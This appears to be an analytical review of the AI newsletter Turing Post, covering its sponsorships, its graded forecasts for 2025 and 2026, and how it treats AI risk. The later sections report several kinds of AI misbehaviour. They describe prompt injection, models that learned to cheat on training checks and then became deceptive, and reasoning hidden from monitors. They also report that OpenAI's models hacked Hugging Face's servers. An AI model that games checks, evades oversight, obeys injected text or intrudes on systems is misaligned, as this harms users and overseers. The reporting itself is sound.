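Besides selling subscriptions, Turing Post runs advertisements labelled "From our partners". An issue in December 2025 opened with one for Qumulo, a data storage company, and an issue in March 2026 opened with one for Teleport, which sells security software for AI agents. In the December issue, Turing Post also asked readers to "click on the partner's link to support us", and it made a similar request in March. Turing Post is open about this, but the request gives readers a reason to click that has nothing to do with the product.

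Other promotions have vaguer labels. Just below its editorial on GPT-5, Turing Post wrote "We recommend" above an invitation to an event held by Nvidia, Databricks and SuperAnnotate. FOD#122 promotes a conference labeled "Recommended" right after the editorial about the bubble. Readers can't tell from either notice whether the organizers paid for it. Se was more direct in May 2026, when Turing Post led with an online conference and she told readers she was co-hosting it.

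She also reports from company events. Two weeks after FOD#122, the digest covered Nvidia's conference "straight from Washington DC", and in November 2025 it led with Microsoft's Ignite conference, according to Turing Post's archive. Reporters have good reason to attend such events, since they can question people there, but the host decides what the week's news will be.

Turing Post rules out vendor-driven stories and calls itself "an independent editorial publication", but its principles include no rule about sponsors, paid travel or keeping advertising sales separate from editing. That separation is hard for a small publication. An older biography on HackerNoon says Se handled all sponsor relations at TheSequence, her previous newsletter.

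None of this shows that a sponsor has changed what the digest prints. FOD#122 is some evidence that Nvidia, at least, can't count on favorable coverage, because Turing Post questioned the company's largest deal two months after promoting its event. This was a fairly weak test of independence, though, since Bloomberg had already published the criticism. Influence would be more likely to show in stories Se didn't write, or in press announcements she included in the roundup without questioning them. Finding it would require comparing her treatment of sponsors and their competitors over many issues.

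The comparison may get harder. Turing Post invites readers to follow it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In 2026, Turing Post made a video about Nvidia's reported $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face.

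## How real does it think AI progress is, and have its forecasts held up?

Throughout 2025, Turing Post treated AI progress as real and useful, but considered the systems unreliable and AGI far off. Turing Post's *FOD#130* (2025), published on 8 December, gives the fullest version of this view. It says that building an agent had proved easy but making it reliable was "excruciatingly hard", that AGI was "nowhere near ready", and that 2025 was the year "we finally got used to AI". Se had written in June that AI was becoming as unremarkable as Wi-Fi, and she repeated the comparison in Turing Post later in December.

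This was a common view at the time. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes 2025 as a period of skepticism about AGI arriving soon. In early 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Turing Post graded its forecasts a few weeks before this shift.

### What the builders said

Much of the year's evidence came from people who make AI products, such as those Se interviewed at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2025. They included Simon Willison, an independent engineer who tests models by having them draw a pelican on a bicycle, and Solomon Hykes of the software company Docker.

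One of them had watched Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately solve a problem that a person couldn't work out, and decided the model was "smarter than me". Others were impressed by models that ran on a laptop and felt as good as GPT-4, or by OpenAI's o3 searching the web partway through its reasoning and changing its approach.

Their list of what wasn't ready is more specific than most complaints about hype. Getting agents to work together added a lot of complexity, and few people had put such systems into production. Nobody had solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. Turing Post summarized the problem as two and a half years old, with models "still fundamentally gullible".

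They disagreed most about agents. Some already used them for most of their coding. Others expected agents to become a large part of their work within six months if reliability improved, and a third group thought the excitement came more from demonstrations than from everyday use. Some also correctly predicted that coding agents would become much more mainstream by the end of the year.

The sample was small and informal, and Turing Post doesn't report how many people held each view. Asking people for their "holy shit" moment also assumes they had one.

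### Grading the forecasts for 2025

Turing Post asks its readers for predictions every December. *#78* (2024) invited them for 2025 and made none of its own. Se quoted Saint-Exupéry's line that the task is to enable the future rather than foresee it, and added that choosing the right predictions helps bring about the future people want. This blurs the difference between a forecast and a wish.

Two weeks later, Turing Post's *#80* printed the experts' answers with short "We think" passages in between. FOD#130 graded some of them a year later:

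| Who | Forecast for 2025 | Turing Post's grade |
|---|---|---|
| François Chollet and Turing Post | Models will think more before they answer | Right |
| François Chollet | Models will solve ARC-AGI | Too optimistic |
| Turing Post | Google will "start to dominate the scene" | Right |
| John K. Thompson, of the consultancy EY | AGI will arrive around 2250 | Right that AGI isn't near |
| John K. Thompson | Companies will deploy millions of agents | Wrong |
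| Will Schenk and Maxime Labonne, who both work on AI | Small models will become useful and popular | "Directionally right" |
| swyx, a podcaster and conference organizer | Every text box will offer instant voice input | Directionally right |

The forecast about thinking was right, but Turing Post takes too much credit for it. It calls "Year of Inference-Time Search" its own "bold bet", but the phrase was Chollet's. Turing Post made a similar forecast in its own words, but it wasn't very bold, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, and Turing Post had already reported on two Chinese rivals in #78.

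Turing Post had also predicted that smarter, smaller models would challenge Nvidia's hardware dominance. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Chollet, in a post quoted in the same part of #80, had instead expected that more thinking would make AI more expensive to run and that chipmakers such as Nvidia would benefit. FOD#130 leaves out the Nvidia forecast. Whether its grade for Chollet on ARC-AGI is right depends on what "solved" means, since o3 reached the contest's target score on the original puzzles within days of #80, but not under the contest's rules.

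"Start to dominate" is too vague to grade. Turing Post cites two events, OpenAI declaring an internal "Code Red" over Google's Gemini 3 and Turing Post canceling its own $200 ChatGPT subscription, which are decent evidence that Google had caught up. Labonne's forecast that OpenAI would lose its lead as Anthropic and Google competed with it was more precise and has held up better.

One year is too short to confirm Thompson's AGI forecast, because 2025 would have ended without AGI even if it were going to arrive in 2027. His numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since he gave both 2250 and another 100 to 200 years, a range that ends before 2250.

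Turing Post says his agents "missed the mark" but doesn't estimate how many there were. The number depends on what counts as an agent, and Turing Post had correctly predicted that people would still be confused about that in 2025. The investor Elad Gil probably made the best forecast about agents, though FOD#130 doesn't grade it. He expected agents to be at an early stage, with a few areas starting to scale and many companies calling their products "agentic" whether they were or not.

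Three weeks after saying that agents had stalled, Turing Post wrote that agents had moved on to "orchestrating discovery". Its leading example was Kosmos, a research agent with 79.4% accuracy and at least seven new scientific discoveries. Both judgements can be true, because a scientist can check an agent's findings and discard the fifth that are wrong, but a company can't accept that error rate in its invoices.

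The evidence for small models is weaker than the grade suggests. Turing Post names three models as examples from 2025. But Microsoft released Phi-3 Mini in April 2024, and Alibaba released the first Qwen2.5-Coder models that September, so both were out before the experts made their forecasts. Only rStar-Math, from January 2025, is new enough to count.

Turing Post had better evidence in its year-end reading list, but misreported it. It wrote that a Stanford study found local models 5.3 times more efficient than sending questions to the cloud. Jon Saad-Falcon, who worked on the study, explained in the same entry that 5.3 was the improvement over two years, and that local chips were still less efficient than data-center chips running the same model. The forecast still looks sound, since he reported that local models matched or beat cloud routing on three of four benchmarks.

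FOD#130 also credits Ronen Eldan of Microsoft Research with predicting the rise of small models. He had actually predicted that language models would begin to help mathematicians significantly by proving some of the smaller results in a paper. Turing Post had printed this under the heading "The year of smaller models", which may explain the mix-up. FOD#130 therefore missed a good forecast, since by February 2026 Turing Post was reporting that a Google DeepMind system had produced mathematics papers, some entirely by itself.

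Turing Post changed swyx's forecast about voice input when grading it. He had said that by 2025 it would be "inconceivable" for a text box not to offer instant voice input, which was false, since many web forms still didn't. Turing Post remembered him as saying that voice would become the default, admitted that people still typed a lot, and called him directionally right. A forecast can be directionally right but wrong about how much and how soon, so the grade is little help in judging whether the forecast was useful.

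One of the better forecasts, which went ungraded, was swyx's prediction of a major court ruling in favor of AI companies that train on public content. In June 2025, two American judges largely sided with Anthropic and Meta over training on books, though Anthropic still faced claims over keeping pirated copies.

Some judgements in these issues were implicit forecasts. In #78, Turing Post wrote that "innovation might be hard" for China, whose strength it saw as copying and improving. A year later it recommended DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with a new way of handling long texts.

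### Se's expectations for 2026

Guests made most of the predictions for 2026 in the late December issue. Shanea Leven, who runs the AI company Empromptu, predicted that companies would demand systems with at least 95% reliability and that "the chat box dies in 2026". The programmer Steve Yegge said that anyone still using a conventional code editor by the summer would no longer be a good engineer. Se replied "Oof" to that, but "totally" agreed with his other prediction, that 2026 would be the year of technical people coding.

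Se gave her own views at the end. She expected the gap between people who use AI and people who refuse it to become "structural", and compared the refusers to people who kept their horses when machines arrived. She thought knowing how to check AI's work would become a basic skill. She expected the advantage to go to "Operators", a term she took from Leven and broadened to mean people who decide where AI belongs and what it may do. She planned to watch for breakthroughs in AI science, robots doing mundane tasks, new architectures and new types of education.

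Most of this is hard to score, because Se gave no measure of the adoption gap or of how many people check AI's answers. Her comparison with horses also assumes people who avoid AI are just late. Some avoid it for other reasons, including the unreliability she wrote about for much of December.

She was more specific in FOD#129, on 1 December, which discusses Andrej Karpathy's argument that AI can automate whatever people can verify, whereas older software was limited to tasks they could write rules for. A task is verifiable if a machine can reset, repeat and score it. Code with good tests qualifies, but business strategy doesn't. Se used this argument to forecast that progress would be fast wherever machines could check the results and would "stall" elsewhere, and that 2026 would be the year of "autonomous QA loops", in which agents continually test other agents.

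### Checking them against 2026

The judgement that agents had stalled soon looked dated, at least for software. In February 2026, Se wrote that people who used the best models every day had seen AI shift from "a helpful tool" toward "an independent worker". By late 2026, the best agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A simple calculation helps to explain how agents could seem stuck and then improve so quickly. It comes from the subject of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), one of the papers on Turing Post's year-end list, in which Akshit Sinha and colleagues blame failures on long tasks mainly on small errors that add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and never corrects a mistake, then

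chance of finishing *n* steps = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. That improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it turns a frustrating product into a useful one. Leven's 95% would be a respectable success rate for whole tasks, but if it were the rate for each step, an agent would finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

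METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete tasks of a little over two hours half the time, but for it to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks had to be under half an hour. Turing Post was right that reliability lagged behind what agents could sometimes do, but "stalled" was the wrong word for something improving this fast.

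Se's rule about verification has held up better. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes in its main evidence METR's graph, a mathematics breakthrough by OpenAI, and AI's continued struggle to run a business. Results in mathematics and software are easy to check. A business can be measured by its profit, but nobody can rerun the same year a thousand times. This pattern fits her forecast, although it rests on only a few cases. "AI science" was also a good choice for her list of likely breakthroughs.

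Something close to the testing loops Se predicted has also appeared. In May 2026, Turing Post described Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small model, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if the score improves and tries again. Karpathy chooses the score and the budget but no longer approves each step. Unlike the agents Se predicted, this one improves a model rather than testing another agent.

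The forecast leaves out that an agent can cheat on the test. Automatic checking can make agents better at a task, but it also rewards them for fooling the checker. The paper list in FOD#129 includes a study of models that learned to cheat in training and then became deceptive in other ways, but the editorial doesn't mention this problem.

The guests' predictions were easier to test, and some held up poorly, including the predicted death of the chat box. In April 2026 Turing Post reported that OpenAI was approaching a billion weekly users, most of whom presumably used a chat box.

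### Risk, without the doomsday

Turing Post complained in June 2024 that talk of AGI had turned to "doomsday scenarios", but it also covers safety. It wrote favorably about Bengio's LawZero, which aims to build AI that understands the world without acting in it. Turing Post summed up the idea as "oversight over ambition" but didn't ask whether companies would want such a system when they were selling agents.

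Turing Post has also written about whether people can follow a model's reasoning. In October 2025, it warned that if the thinking stays hidden, "so do the biases and failures inside it". In December, it reported on OpenAI's research into monitoring what models write while they reason, and suggested that such monitoring might become "a critical safety layer".

Turing Post doesn't distinguish between two kinds of hidden reasoning. A company can hide a model's written notes from users but still read them, so its staff may be able to catch the model planning something harmful. A model that reasons in numbers instead of words leaves no such notes. Written notes are an imperfect record of what a model is doing, but they are easier to check than numbers. The October editorial presents several methods for reasoning in numbers as promising ways to cut costs, without mentioning that they could make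 failures harder to find.

Se's objections to alarm are partly about its effect on people. In February 2026 she answered a widely read essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who had compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic spread. She agreed that the pace had changed and that people who work at screens were exposed, but complained that the comparison made readers anxious and led to burnout. Those effects, even if real, have no bearing on whether Shumer was right. Her better argument was that "Capability is one curve. Adoption is another." Regulation, liability and office politics slow some industries more than others, so his estimate of one to five years was too neat.

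In April she wrote about OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose files have names like SOUL.md and DREAMS.md. She liked these names because users can open the files and see that nothing mysterious is going on, and she wrote that there was "no Terminator script behind it". She also said she doesn't support the view that AI may be sentient, and that people should learn to live with these systems "without falling into doom scenarios".

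This mixes up two largely unrelated questions. An agent doesn't need feelings to delete someone's files or obey a malicious email. Reading an agent's memory files is useful, but it doesn't show how the underlying model chooses its actions. In February, Turing Post gave its highest recommendation to a paper arguing that isolated groups of agents that keep changing themselves will inevitably become less safe. That claim is closer to a doom scenario than anything in the April editorial.

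Se was more worried in her May 2026 editorial. She wrote that systems that improve themselves need "rigorous, continuous verification and alignment", where alignment means that they do what people actually want. She called both very hard because "we still do not really know how these machines 'think.'" She gave no date for AGI and didn't say whether companies should slow down. In early July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face's servers, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Se's editorial came out two months earlier, so it wasn't a response to the break-in or to the calls for slower development that followed.
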